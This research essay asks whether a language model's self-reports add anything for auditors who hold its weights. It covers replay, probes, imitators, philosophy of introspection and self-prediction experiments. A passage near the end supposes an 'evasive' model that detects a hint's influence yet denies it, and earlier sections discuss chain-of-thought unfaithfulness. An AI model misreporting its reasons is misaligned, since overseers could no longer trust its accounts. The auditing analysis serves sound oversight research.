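# Does a language model's access to its own states stay privileged once auditors hold its weights?

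## What a model can say about itself and what its weights let others see

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Such models power chat assistants like ChatGPT and Claude. People sometimes ask these assistants why they gave an answer, how sure they are of it, or whether some part of the request swayed them. A self-report is what a model says when asked about its own states, reasons or behaviour.

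People's reports about their own mental states carry special weight. Philosophers use the term "privileged access" for a person's special way of knowing those states. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), a study of whether language models have anything similar, gives the example of hunger: people can tell that they are hungry without observing their own behaviour or looking for outside evidence, while everyone else has to rely on such evidence. An outsider may be much better placed when the subject is a language model. An auditor, meaning anyone outside the model who tries to establish facts about it, can sometimes obtain the complete model, copy it, rerun it on the same text and record everything it computes. It is an open question whether the model's own account then adds anything.

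### Tokens, weights and activations

Before a language model processes text, software cuts it into tokens, which are whole common words or fragments of rare ones. In an example from van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues' textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the sentence "Leiden is beautiful in summer." becomes seven tokens, because "Leiden" splits in two and the full stop counts as one. Each token in the model's vocabulary has its own list of numbers, and the model takes in those lists.

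A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it turns input into output. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts them so that the model gives a higher probability to whichever token really came next in a huge body of text. After training, the weights don't change. They are stored as a file, and four billion of them, at two bytes each, take up eight gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick.

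Activations are the temporary numbers that the model computes while it processes a particular text. Nearly all current language models share a design called the transformer, a stack of layers that work one after another. Gemma 3-4B, a small model from Google, has 34 layers. For every token it carries a list of 2,560 numbers up through the stack, and researchers call this running list the residual stream. Each layer adds to it twice. An attention module brings in information from the tokens up to that point, and then a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms the result at each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of models, give the rule, which in simplified notation reads:

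h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ)

Here h(ℓ) is the list of numbers after layer ℓ, and the last two terms are what that layer's attention module and MLP contribute. After the last layer, the model converts the latest token's list into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass. Software then picks a token, either the most probable one (greedy decoding) or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and starts the next pass.

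### Why a second party can recompute the state

Only the weights and the text so far go into a forward pass. Van Duijn and colleagues describe language models as memory-less functions, because nothing carries over from one call to the next unless someone supplies it again. A chatbot seems to remember the start of a conversation because the software around it feeds the earlier exchanges back in. The activations at any token therefore depend only on the weights and the tokens up to that point. Anyone who has both can recompute the activations by running a copy of the model on the recorded text, a procedure called replay.

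One objection is that deployed models do keep something from token to token. To avoid reprocessing the whole text for each new token, the software stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every past token at every layer, and the attention modules use them later. If this store, called the KV cache, held anything that the text and weights do not determine, an auditor with the weights and a transcript would miss it.

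The key-value cache saves time but holds no information beyond what is in the residual stream, according to Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*. To get a key or a value, the model rescales the residual stream and multiplies it by a fixed matrix of weights. For keys, it also applies a rotation that depends on the token's position. The researchers had six models from four families generate 30 tokens with the cache and 30 without it, under greedy decoding, and the tokens matched every time. They also copied the residual streams from a run on one task into a run on another, layer by layer, and found zero divergence between the patched and the original output probabilities. The models were small, from 135 million to 4 billion weights, but the proof depends on the architecture, not the size. In layers that attend only to a window of recent tokens, recomputing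 a key exactly also requires the token's place within the window, which an auditor can reproduce.

Random sampling does not prevent replay either, because chance enters only when the software picks a token, and the transcript records which token it picked. The replay matches the original run exactly if both do their arithmetic in the same order. Different hardware may use a different order, and rounding can then change the last digits. The transcript also has to be complete, including any developer instructions the user could not see and any reasoning the model wrote before its answer.

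Replay gives an auditor a great many unlabeled numbers. For Gemma 3-4B, the residual stream alone comes to about 87,000 numbers per token (2,560 at each of 34 layers), and a page of text runs to hundreds of tokens. An auditor can have a perfect record of a model's state without knowing what it means. If self-report is still useful to an auditor who holds the weights, it should be for interpreting that record.

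### Why brains are different

Neuroscientists have no equivalent of replay. *State of Brain Emulation* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025), a review of attempts to model whole brains on computers, reports that no method has yet recorded individual pulses from at least 90% of the neurons in any organism's brain. To map the wiring, technicians preserve the tissue after death, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and image them, so nobody can run that brain again.

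Larger brains are harder to map. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and scientists can map every connection among them. A human brain has around 86 billion, and the University of Warwick's *How close are we to a digital twin human brain* puts mapping them all far beyond present technical and economic means. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that recent wiring maps of zebrafish larvae cost roughly $100 per neuron. At that price, mapping a human brain would cost about $8.6 trillion, and mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace.

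*Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) explains why artificial networks have none of these problems. Researchers can record every neuron's response to millions of inputs without noise, and return later to find the same neurons unchanged. They can read the strength of every connection, and easily switch a neuron off or force it to a chosen value. Researchers at different institutions can also study the identical network. Those who work on InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, know one particular unit in it as the car detector.

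A person's report of hunger doesn't have to compete with this kind of outside evidence, because nobody can put the same brain through the same morning again, this time with breakfast, and compare the results.

### What an auditor can do

Call the model whose states are in question the target model. An auditor who wants to know something about it has these options:

- Ask the target model, and treat its self-report as evidence.
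- Run it again on an edited input and see whether its behaviour changes, which is a counterfactual rerun.
- Replay the recorded text and apply a probe, a small classifier trained to read one property from the activations.
- Train an explainer model, a language model that describes activations in words.
- Train an imitator, a different model that learns from the target's behaviour to predict what the target will do.

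These methods require different levels of access. Questioning the model, rerunning it on edited inputs, and collecting answers to train an imitator require only the ability to send text and receive replies. Probes and explainers need activations, which in practice means that the auditor has the weights or the help of someone who does. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) points out that, in one experiment, an observer who can sample the model's choices many times can learn a fact that an observer who sees only a single conversation cannot.

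### The professor's hint

Suppose a model receives a multiple-choice question, and the prompt includes the sentence "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B." The model answers B. Did the hint cause the answer?

The model's answer alone cannot show whether the professor's hint changed its choice. Without the hint, the model might have chosen C, or it might have chosen B anyway. It might also have slightly favored B already, with the hint only strengthening that preference.

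Researchers have used this set-up, or close variants, for some time. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) attributes the opinion to a professor because models at the time responded less to the user's opinion. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) still includes the professor among its cues, along with others such as a snippet of grading code that gives an answer away, and points every cue at a wrong option. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), the hint always names an option other than the model's first choice, and only the cases where the model switches to it count. These precautions make sense in a laboratory, because a switch to an option the model had passed over is strong evidence that the hint caused it. An auditor with one transcript from ordinary use can't see whether the model switched.

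The case is useful because we can find out whether the hint changed the answer. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) run the model on a question with and without a similar hint. If the model's most likely answer differs between the two runs, the hint made the difference. Few self-reports can be checked this well. For instance, we can't check a model's statement about its goals by deleting a single sentence.

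The simplest approach is to ask the model. At the end of the transcript, the auditor adds a question about whether the professor's opinion affected the answer. The model then processes the whole text, and attention at the new tokens draws on keys and values from the old ones, including those at the point where the model produced B. The earlier computation can therefore influence the later report through more than the visible words. But the transcript also contains an expert's opinion and an answer that agrees with it, so the model could simply guess that one led to the other, as any competent reader could. A "yes" looks the same either way. For this reason, *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) holds that a self-report should be more accurate than the judgment of another model given the same prompt and text.

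Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and an auditor might search that reasoning for the professor. A mention is weak evidence by itself. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* notes that a model can bring up the hint in a final check, or while comparing answers, even if the hint didn't influence the reasoning.

A counterfactual rerun tests whether the professor's hint affected the answer without relying on what the model says about itself. The auditor deletes the hint, leaves everything else unchanged, and looks at the new answer. If the software picks tokens at random, one run each way is not enough, and the auditor has to compare how often the model answers B with and without the hint.

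The auditor would first collect many hinted questions, use reruns to label each one by whether the hint changed the answer, and save the activations from the hinted runs. The auditor would then train a probe on those activations to distinguish the two groups. With the trained probe, the auditor could classify a new case by replaying its transcript once.

An explainer could take the same activations and describe in a sentence what they represent, which might include the professor's opinion. Li and colleagues train explainers on a related task, in which they use the text of the prompt to predict whether the target's answer would change without the hint, and what the new answer would be. Barez and colleagues note that researchers typically start an explainer from a copy of the target model. That makes it harder to distinguish an outside instrument from a model with extra training in self-report.

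The imitator learns from many of the target's answers, some given with hints and some without, and predicts what the target would have answered here if the professor had said nothing. It does this without using the target's activations. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) describes the corresponding contest, in which one model predicts its own behaviour and a second model, trained on the first one's outputs, tries to match its accuracy. Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate a known weakness of imitation with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may reproduce the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely invent one. Experiments are needed to determine how much of a target's response to hints can be learned from its answers, like the diarist's style, and how much cannot, like the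 missing memory.

### Reliability and cost

Is the model's report about the hint more reliable than what the auditor can find out by other means, and does it take less computation? The answers may differ. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) favours a definition of introspection that combines the two questions. The process must be more reliable than any other process a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less.

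In the professor example, the auditor already suspects one sentence, so deleting it and rerunning the model is about as quick as asking the model. In a prompt of several pages, the influence could come from any passage, or from two passages that only have an effect together, and someone has to think of the right deletion before a rerun can confirm the influence.

If self-reports remain more reliable than other methods, they can reveal what those methods miss, such as an influence that nobody thought to delete or a property for which nobody has trained a probe. If they are no more reliable but take less work, they are still a useful first pass for deciding where to apply the slower methods. Li and colleagues lean toward this view, expecting self-descriptions to offer fast access to a model's internals but insisting on checking them against more rigorous techniques when the stakes are high.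 If self-reports have neither advantage, they are just more output to verify, and an auditor who holds the weights could do without them. An auditor without the weights may still have to ask the model, with fewer ways to tell whether its answers are true.

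## What makes access privileged, and over whom

Philosophers who say that people have privileged access to their own minds usually mean two things. The first, about security, is that people's beliefs about their own mental states are less open to error than their other beliefs. The second, about method, is that people reach those beliefs in a way that nobody else can use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003) presents these as separate claims, and someone could have a method that nobody else can use and still often be wrong.

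The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* describes a 1977 experiment in which the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson laid out four identical pairs of stockings in a row and asked people which was the best quality. People preferred the pair at one end by almost four to one. Nobody gave position as a reason, and those asked about it directly said it had played no part. Much as in the case of the professor's hint, something in the situation influenced the choice, and the chooser's explanation left it out. Wilson later narrowed the conclusion, accepting that people do have privileged access to the causes of their responses when those causes are conscious.

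"Privileged access" has also covered many different claims. *Varieties of Privileged Access* (Alston, 1971) alone contains well over a dozen senses, according to an older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge*. The strongest is infallibility, which means that a person cannot be mistaken about their own current mental states. Indubitability is weaker and means that nobody could have grounds for doubting what the person believes about those states. Incorrigibility is weaker still, since other people might have grounds for doubt, but never enough to show that the person is wrong.

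Alston also warns against treating an inability to doubt as an advantage. Small children often cannot imagine that their parents are mistaken, but this does not make them better informed. Similarly, if a chatbot is completely sure that the professor's opinion had no effect on its answer, its confidence is evidence only if confident answers are right more often than less confident ones.

Self-report can be useful to an auditor even if none of these strong claims is true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a looser definition, on which a person has privileged access if they are in a better position than anyone else to learn about their own mental states. This definition is comparative, so whether access is privileged depends on who else is trying to learn about those states and what equipment they have.

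### Could a brain scanner overrule a sincere report?

In the 1960s, several philosophers considered an observer with very good equipment. The psychologist Paul Meehl wrote about an "autocerebroscopist", someone who watches a readout of their own brain while reporting what they experience. If the readout and the report disagreed, we would have to reject one of them.

D. M. Armstrong, an Australian philosopher, argued that the report could be the one that was wrong. He reasoned that a pain and a person's awareness of it are distinct, so either could occur without the other. He compared awareness to a mechanical scanner, which cannot be the same thing as what it scans. Jackson (1973), in *Is there a good argument against the incorrigibility thesis?*, replied that two distinct things can still be inseparable. For example, a husband and his wife are different people, but he could not be a husband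 without a wife.

Jackson also considered the scanner. Suppose scientists find one brain state that goes with believing you are in pain and another that goes with being in pain, and one day they see only the belief state. He agreed that this would be strong evidence that the belief was mistaken, but strong evidence can mislead. Someone who thinks such mistakes are impossible would have to say that the scientists' correlation had failed, however well confirmed, because on that view a single honest report can overturn it.

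Richard Rorty treated privileged access as a matter of practice. In *Mind-Body Identity, Privacy, and Categories* (1965), he imagined future scientists asking people to say "My G-fibers are firing" instead of "I'm in pain." He compared sensations to the demons that a tribe might use to explain illness, which modern medicine does not disprove but leaves out of its simpler account. According to Tortoreto's *Privileged Accessibility as Incorrigibility* (2024), by 1970 Rorty was defining a belief as incorrigible if no accepted procedure would make it rational to believe the opposite. Sikora, in *Rorty's Mark of the Mental and His Disappearance Theory*, stresses the word "currently" in Rorty's claim that people treat sincere reports as incorrigible. A sufficiently good scanner would provide such a procedure and end the reports' special authority.

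The best objection is that to build the scanner, researchers first have to ask people when they are in pain, so that they can find out which brain state goes with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Alvin Goldman with this "problem of calibration". Tortoreto gives the example of a patient who consistently reports intense pain while imaging finds no activity in the regions that usually process it. Researchers' trust in the scanner rests on earlier reports, so it is hard to see why its result should override this one, and Tortoreto sides with the patient.

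This objection is much weaker for language models, at least on some questions. An auditor can calibrate a probe for the professor's hint against the results of counterfactual reruns, which don't rely on the model's own account. The objection is still strong for any supposed state that makes no difference to behaviour, such as a preference the model never acts on, because the auditor could then calibrate a probe only against the model's own report.

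### The thermometer and the temperature setting

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, count a language model's self-report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state of the model and that state helped cause the report. This definition, which they call lightweight, does not require any comparison between observers.

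Comșa and Shanahan first asked Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. The description included reading the poem aloud several times. They do not count this as introspection, because the description most likely came from the many human writers in the training data who have described how they work.

Their second case concerns temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. Before the software picks the next token, it divides the model's score for each possible token by the temperature and then converts the results into probabilities:

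p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

Here z(i) is the score for token i, T is the temperature, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. When the temperature is near zero, sampling nearly always picks the highest-scoring token, and raising it makes unlikely tokens more probable.

When Comșa and Shanahan asked the older Gemini Pro 1.0 to estimate its temperature, it usually replied that it didn't have one. So they had it write a sentence about elephants and then judge from the sentence whether its temperature was high or low. At a setting of 0.5, it wrote "Elephants are the largest land animals on Earth" and answered LOW. At 1.5, it wrote "Relentless hordes stampeded across flood plains for love hidden in quivering scents" and answered HIGH. The temperature affected the sentence, and the sentence led to the answer, so the model's report meets the lightweight definition. Comșa and Shanahan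 offer these exchanges as illustrations and note that the model's judgments were not always right.

*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* objects to the lightweight definition with an example. An experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature, then wakes them and shows them the thermometer. The person reads it and correctly reports a fever. Their internal state caused the reading, and the reading caused the report, so the lightweight definition counts this as introspection, even though anyone else in the room could have read the same thermometer.

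The paper therefore defines introspection by comparison, as a process that gives information about a model's internal states more reliably than any process available to a third party "without special knowledge of the situation" that uses the same amount of computation or less. Introspection may still be wrong quite often, as long as the third party's alternatives are less reliable. The speed of the hardware doesn't matter.

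Two experiments tested the temperature case against this standard, using GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the first, the researchers asked each model to write a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from the game *World of Warcraft*) and then say whether its temperature was high or low. The prompt asked for a factual sentence, a crazy one, or simply a sentence. They ran each of the nine resulting prompts three times at every temperature from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1, for 567 runs per model.

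The wording of the request affected the answers far more than the temperature did, because the models based their answers on how odd the sentence was. All four nearly always answered HIGH after a crazy sentence and LOW after a factual one, whatever the temperature. Three of the four also answered HIGH more often for the imaginary creatures than for elephants.

For the second experiment, the researchers kept only the sentences written at temperatures of 0.5 or below and 1.5 or above. They showed each sentence, with a description of its prompt, to all four models and asked each model to judge the temperature at which it was written. This let them compare a model's accuracy on a sentence it had just written, on one of its own sentences presented as the work of an unspecified language model, and on another model's sentence. Accuracy was no better than chance, and models judged their own sentences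 no more accurately than each other's.

This is good evidence against privileged access to temperature in these models, but temperature is an awkward test for the general question. Software applies it after the forward pass, so the activations that produce a token do not depend on the temperature used to pick that token. Temperature affects only which tokens the software picks. A model could in principle detect that the chosen tokens differ from the ones it had predicted, because attention gives it access to its earlier computations. Another model reading the same text would lack those predictions, but an auditor with the weights could replay the text, recover the scores behind every choice, and calculate which temperature makes the actual choices most likely. Given enough text, this would be much more accurate than asking the model.

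### Which observer does the model have to beat?

Other definitions compare the model with different observers. Belinda Li's *Introspective Interpretability* (2026) defines a model's access as privileged if the model describes its own behaviour and mechanisms more faithfully than a second model could. The second model can see the first one's inputs and outputs, and both must have equal resources for training and answering. Counting training matters because probes, explainers and imitators all need a lot of it before they can answer anything.

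Li wants to rule out explanations that a model produces by running itself and describing the result, since a second model could run the same simulations and do equally well. She allows the first model to write out some reasoning before it answers, provided the second model could not reconstruct the explanation from that reasoning alone.

*In-Context Neurofeedback* defines "strict" privileged access relative to an observer who knows only the model's input and output texts, with no limit on the observer's resources. A model has this access to a quantity if it can reliably recover the quantity from its internal states, which encode it, but the observer cannot reliably recover it from the texts. Some researchers also require the model to compute something about its own state, not merely be in it. This requirement becomes important with probes.

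The experiment in the same paper shows what "strict" means. The researchers told four open-weight models to repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns and maximise a score, without telling them how to earn it. The score came from a probe that measured a property of the model's internal representation of the sentence, such as how positive it was. Since the visible sentence stayed the same, a reader of the transcript could not tell what the score was measuring. The models showed some control over the score in some settings, but the effects were small and inconsistent. The researchers knew the score exactly on every turn because their probe had produced it. Any access the models had to the measured property was therefore strictly privileged over a transcript reader, but not over the researchers.

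Barez and colleagues likewise define the "privileged access hypothesis" relative to an outsider who studies only behaviour. They conclude that such access is possible for certain tasks under favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable. Even a sound positive result of this kind can provide little evidence of privilege over an auditor who reads activations.

### Privilege as a quantity

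A formula makes the dependence on the observer easier to see. Let S be the process of asking the target model a certain kind of question about itself and reading its answer. For any process P, let R(P) be its reliability, meaning how often it gives the right answer, and let C(P) be its computational cost. Finally, let O(a) be the set of processes open to an observer at access level a. The condition from *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* then becomes:

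R(S) > max { R(P) : P ∈ O(a), C(P) ≤ C(S) }

In words, self-report has to be more reliable than the best thing the observer can do for the same computation or less. The size of the model's advantage is the difference between the two sides:

A(a) = R(S) − max { R(P) : P ∈ O(a), C(P) ≤ C(S) }

The model has privileged access at level a if A(a) is greater than zero.

The access levels form a ladder. An observer who can sample outputs can also read a single text, and one who can read activations can also sample outputs. Someone who can intervene on activations can do all of these things. Each set of processes contains the one before it:

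O(text) ⊆ O(sampling) ⊆ O(activations) ⊆ O(intervention)

Greater access can't make an observer's best available method less accurate, because the observer can ignore the new options. So as access grows, the model's advantage, A(a), can only shrink or stay the same. Suppose, with invented figures, that self-report is right 80% of the time. If the best available method is right 65% of the time for a reader, 75% for someone who can sample and 82% for someone who can read activations, the model's advantage falls from 15 points to 5 and then to −2, even though the model hasn't changed.

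The definition refers to any process open to the observer, including methods nobody has invented yet, but an experiment can compare self-report only with methods its designers thought of. For a given way of asking the model, the measured advantage is therefore an upper limit, and a better probe could reduce it.

### The copy argument

At the level of someone who holds the weights, there appears to be a short proof that privileged access is impossible:

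1. Apart from chance in picking tokens, a model's answer depends only on its weights and the text it receives.
2. An auditor with the weights and the complete transcript can give a copy of the model the same text, followed by the same question.
3. The copy does the same computation as the original, so it is right equally often and costs the same to run.
4. The auditor therefore has a process whose reliability is R(S) and whose cost is C(S). The maximum in the formula is at least R(S), and A(a) cannot be greater than zero.

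The original model can answer with less computation than a copy only while it has a key-value cache that the copy lacks. If the cache is still in memory, the original can answer at once, whereas the copy has to process the whole transcript first. But an auditor who runs the original can copy the cache too, and if the cache is gone, the original also has to reprocess the transcript.

Most of the argument is already in the literature on introspection. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* counts prompting the model as something a third party can do, and so denies that a model is introspecting when it generates text and then infers its temperature from that text. Comșa and Shanahan point out that any language model could receive another's conversation history and act as if it had been the speaker. They treat this as a problem about whether a single entity is introspecting,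 and partly avoid it by asking for the sentence and the self-report in one response. A copy of the same weights makes the problem worse, because the copy can take over in the middle of a response and compute what the original would have computed.

An auditor can often do better than the original. The first answer may depend on the question's phrasing, and the auditor can try other phrasings on fresh copies that have no record of earlier attempts. Gemini Pro 1.0 answered that it had no temperature under one prompt and estimated it correctly under another. If any phrasing the auditor can feasibly try works better than the one in S, the model's advantage over the auditor is negative.

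The argument doesn't strictly require the weights either, because anyone who can send the complete transcript back to the same model can ask it the same question. But outsiders often lack the hidden instructions or the model's unshown reasoning, and they have to trust that the developer is still running the same model.

### Three ways to respond

One response is that people who hold the weights are not the intended observers. The phrase "without special knowledge of the situation" might exclude them, as it presumably excludes the engineer who set the temperature. *In-Context Neurofeedback* excludes them explicitly by limiting the observer to texts. A model could then lose its privileged access on the day its developer published the weights, without any change in the model. This is odd but not absurd, since the tallest person in a room can lose that distinction when someone taller walks in.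 The definition is reasonable for a user who sees only a chat window, but it doesn't help an auditor who holds the weights and wants to know whether asking the model is worthwhile.

Another response is to accept that no model has privileged access over this observer and treat the question as settled. But an auditor also needs to know how accurate the self-reports are, and the test doesn't measure that. A model that described itself perfectly and one that answered at random would both fail, because a copy would match either of them.

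The same reasoning would also wrongly imply that people have no special access to their own states, such as hunger. A doctor can ask a patient "Are you hungry?" and, with almost no effort, learn the answer about as reliably as the patient can report it. But this method works only because it relies on the patient's own access to that hunger.

This suggests a third response, which is to count only the methods that do not use the model's own report. Let O′(a) be the set O(a) without any process that puts the question to the target model or to a copy of it. The advantage becomes:

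A′(a) = R(S) − max { R(P) : P ∈ O′(a), C(P) ≤ C(S) }

A case that Tortoreto discusses supports separating the two quantities. The Hogan twins are joined at the head, with a bridge of tissue between their brains, and they report being directly aware of each other's sensations. If privileged access has to belong to one person alone, neither twin has it for a sensation they share. But the sharing gives outsiders no better access to that sensation. A model and its copy are in a similar position. The model is no longer the only system that can produce its self-report, but the copy doesn't give outsiders a way to check whether the report is true.

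Once we exclude the copy's answer, the sign of A′(a) no longer follows from a definition. One reason to expect it to be positive is that the auditor's replay yields only unlabelled numbers, while the model already has the machinery to turn them into words. Li argues that an outside explainer has to learn this translation from scratch, which should make self-explanation more efficient. One reason to expect it to be negative is that ordinary training rewards a model for likely or helpful text, and a plausible account of one's reasons can be both without being true, whereas a probe is trained on the correct answers. Only experiments can settle which effect is larger, and the result may depend on the kind of question.

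The third response needs a boundary between self-report and outside methods, and an explainer model that started as a copy of the target is hard to place. Its answers come partly from the target's own machinery and partly from the extra training. Li places such systems on a scale from outside tools, with a completely different design from the target, to models that explain themselves. Counting these explainers as outside methods makes the model's advantage look smaller than counting them as improved self-report. Counterfactual reruns and imitators are easier to classify as outside methods because they use the target's behaviour, but neither involves asking the target about itself.

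### Knowing and telling

Philosophers' claims about privileged access nearly always concern sincere reports. Alston quotes C. I. Lewis, who held that a person cannot doubt the content of their present experience but could still "tell a lie about it". The definitions for language models do not require sincerity. R(S) measures how often the answer is right, and an answer can be wrong either because the model lacks the information in a form that could guide its answer, or because it has the information in that form and does not report it.

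When the professor's hint did change the answer, a model may register the influence in a share k of cases, admit it in a share t of those, and otherwise deny it. Its reports are then correct in k × t of the cases. An evasive model that registers the influence 90% of the time and admits it in half of those cases reports correctly 45% of the time. So does a candid model that registers it 45% of the time and always admits it. This measure can't distinguish the two models, and neither can copying, because a copy of an evasive model will be evasive in the same way.

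Tortoreto imagines neuroscientists finding that a woman is thinking of her mother although she says she is thinking of nothing. He assumes that she has lied and that we would want to know why. But even a perfect scan would show only that her report doesn't match her thought, which she might not have noticed. To call her report a lie, the scientists would also need evidence that she was aware of the thought, and that awareness is a different state from the thought.

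An auditor would handle the two models differently. The evasive model contains the information it leaves out of its reports, so rephrasing the question might elicit it and a probe might read it directly. In the 55% of cases where the candid model doesn't mention the hint, it has no information to report, so rephrasing the question will not help. Deleting the hint and rerunning the model works on both.

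## Whether another model trained on its behaviour can match it

Probes, explainers and reruns can remove self-report's advantage only if it has one. A good way to test for that advantage is to train another model, an imitator, only on records of the target's behaviour. If the imitator predicts the target as well as the target predicts itself, the target's predictions give an auditor no information beyond what is in the records.

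### Self-prediction against cross-prediction

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, designed the test that later studies mostly build on or dispute:

1. Give the target a prompt, such as the opening of a sentence from Wikipedia, and record its output.
2. Work out a simple property of that output, such as its second character.
3. Train the target on hypothetical questions of the form "Suppose you received this prompt. What would be the second character of your response?", with the recorded property as the correct answer.
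4. Train an imitator on the same kind of questions and answers about the target.
5. Compare the two models on types of prompt that were not in the training data.

The questions asked for a property of the output because a model asked for the whole output could ignore the hypothetical wording and answer the prompt. Other properties included whether a number would be odd or even and whether a choice would favour wealth. Neither model could write out any reasoning before answering. The researchers trained on 30,000 examples from six datasets and tested on another six.

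Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a stronger model trained on records of Llama's behaviour, predicted it correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour with 49.4% accuracy, compared with 36.6% for Llama trained on GPT-4o's. Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so a difference in general ability can't explain the result. A shortage of examples can't explain it either, because GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. GPT-3.5, a weaker model, had an advantage of only 0.8 points in predicting itself.

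Binder and colleagues then took the GPT-4o model that had learned to predict itself and trained it further on 1,000 ordinary answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no hypothetical questions among them. On new prompts where this training changed the model's behaviour, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. A model relying on memorised facts about itself would have kept predicting the old behaviour.

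The researchers suggest that the model simulates itself. Given "Near the summits of Mount", its earlier layers might arrive at "Fuji" and its later layers might pick out the second letter, "u". This would also explain why the method failed on long outputs, since a model can't compose a story in a single forward pass. Trained models did no better than guessing the most common answer when asked to predict the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of a story's main character or the length of a response.

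Self-simulation gives a model a real advantage over an imitator, but it is of little use to an auditor. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can ask the target a hypothetical question can also send it the prompt. In the notation introduced earlier, R(S) is 48.5% for Llama. Running the prompt once at temperature zero always gives the correct answer, because the researchers obtained the correct answer that way, and with outputs this short it takes about as much compute as asking the hypothetical question. For an observer who can sample outputs, A′(a) is therefore roughly −50 points.

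### Where the imitator catches up

The advantage also disappeared on a question much closer to the professor's hint. Binder and colleagues trained models to predict whether they would change an answer under pressure, for instance when a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama predicted its own reaction with 74.5% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-4o, trained on records of Llama's behaviour, reached 76.5%.

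Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, found similar results for a model's ability to predict whether it will answer correctly. They trained Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5-72B on records of which exam questions each had answered correctly. Without seeing the answers, the two models predicted either one's success about equally well, with accuracies of 77.6% and 78.2% in the comparison the paper highlights. When they could see the answers, Qwen was more accurate at assessing both its own answers and Llama's than Llama was at assessing its own. The researchers attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge of the right answers.

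Both results make sense if models tend to find the same questions hard and give way to the same kinds of pressure. An imitator can then use what it knows about language models in general. Xiao and colleagues also trained a small model on the records of eight models, and on average it beat imitators trained on one target each by about two percentage points. The second letter of a sentence completion depends on the exact word the target would choose, so knowing about language models in general helps less with predicting it.

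### Similarity or self-knowledge?

A model might also predict itself well simply because of similarity. Two models with similar training make similar choices, so each can predict the other's choices from what it would do itself. This method should work best when a model predicts itself, since no other model is as similar to it.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested this explanation on 21 open-weight models with between 1.5 billion and 405 billion weights. They used pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical feature and measured each model's preference in two ways. The direct measure compares the probabilities the model gives to the sentences:

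ΔDirect = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

The other measure, ΔMeta, comes from asking the model which sentence is better English and comparing the probabilities of its possible replies. If a model has privileged access to its own probabilities, its ΔMeta should follow its own ΔDirect more closely than it follows the ΔDirect of a near-identical model.

The researchers compared near-identical models, including versions of the same OLMo model that started from different random weights. On 294 sentence pairs on which the models disagreed, a model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of closely related models. Even the correlation between a model's answers and its own probabilities never exceeded 0.25, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. A second experiment, on choosing the next word in news, encyclopedia text, nonsense sentences and random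 word sequences, gave the same result.

Song and colleagues did not train the models to predict themselves, so their result doesn't contradict that of Binder and colleagues, whose models also predicted themselves poorly before training. But Binder and colleagues never tested an imitator closely related to the target. Llama and GPT-4o differ in their data, design and developer. We don't know how much of the 17-point gap would remain if the imitator were a version of Llama trained from different random initial weights.

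An auditor with the weights could start the imitator from a copy of the target. The same training would then give the imitator the same ability as the target, apart from chance variation between training runs. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* accepts that a model is better at modelling itself than other models are, and attributes this to the model's access to its own learned abstractions. Those abstractions are in the weights, so the auditor has them too.

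### Asking models without special training

Special training is not part of ordinary use, and some 2026 studies leave it out. Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, introduced Introspect-Bench, a set of four tasks:

- predicting a particular word, from the first to the tenth, of the model's own response;
- predicting, without reasoning, which side of an ethical dilemma the model would choose after reasoning;
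- working out which of five similar questions produced one of the model's responses;
- writing indirect clues to a secret word for a fresh copy of the model to guess.

Across the tasks, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021, so a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in fifty). GPT-5.2's self-prediction also extended beyond its next few words, since its forecasts of its reasoned choices in the dilemmas were closer to those choices than its immediate answers were. However, the other models had no records of the target's behaviour to learn from, and outperforming them is much easier than outperforming a model trained on such records. The clue task also leaves little room for differences, since nearly every model scored above 90%.

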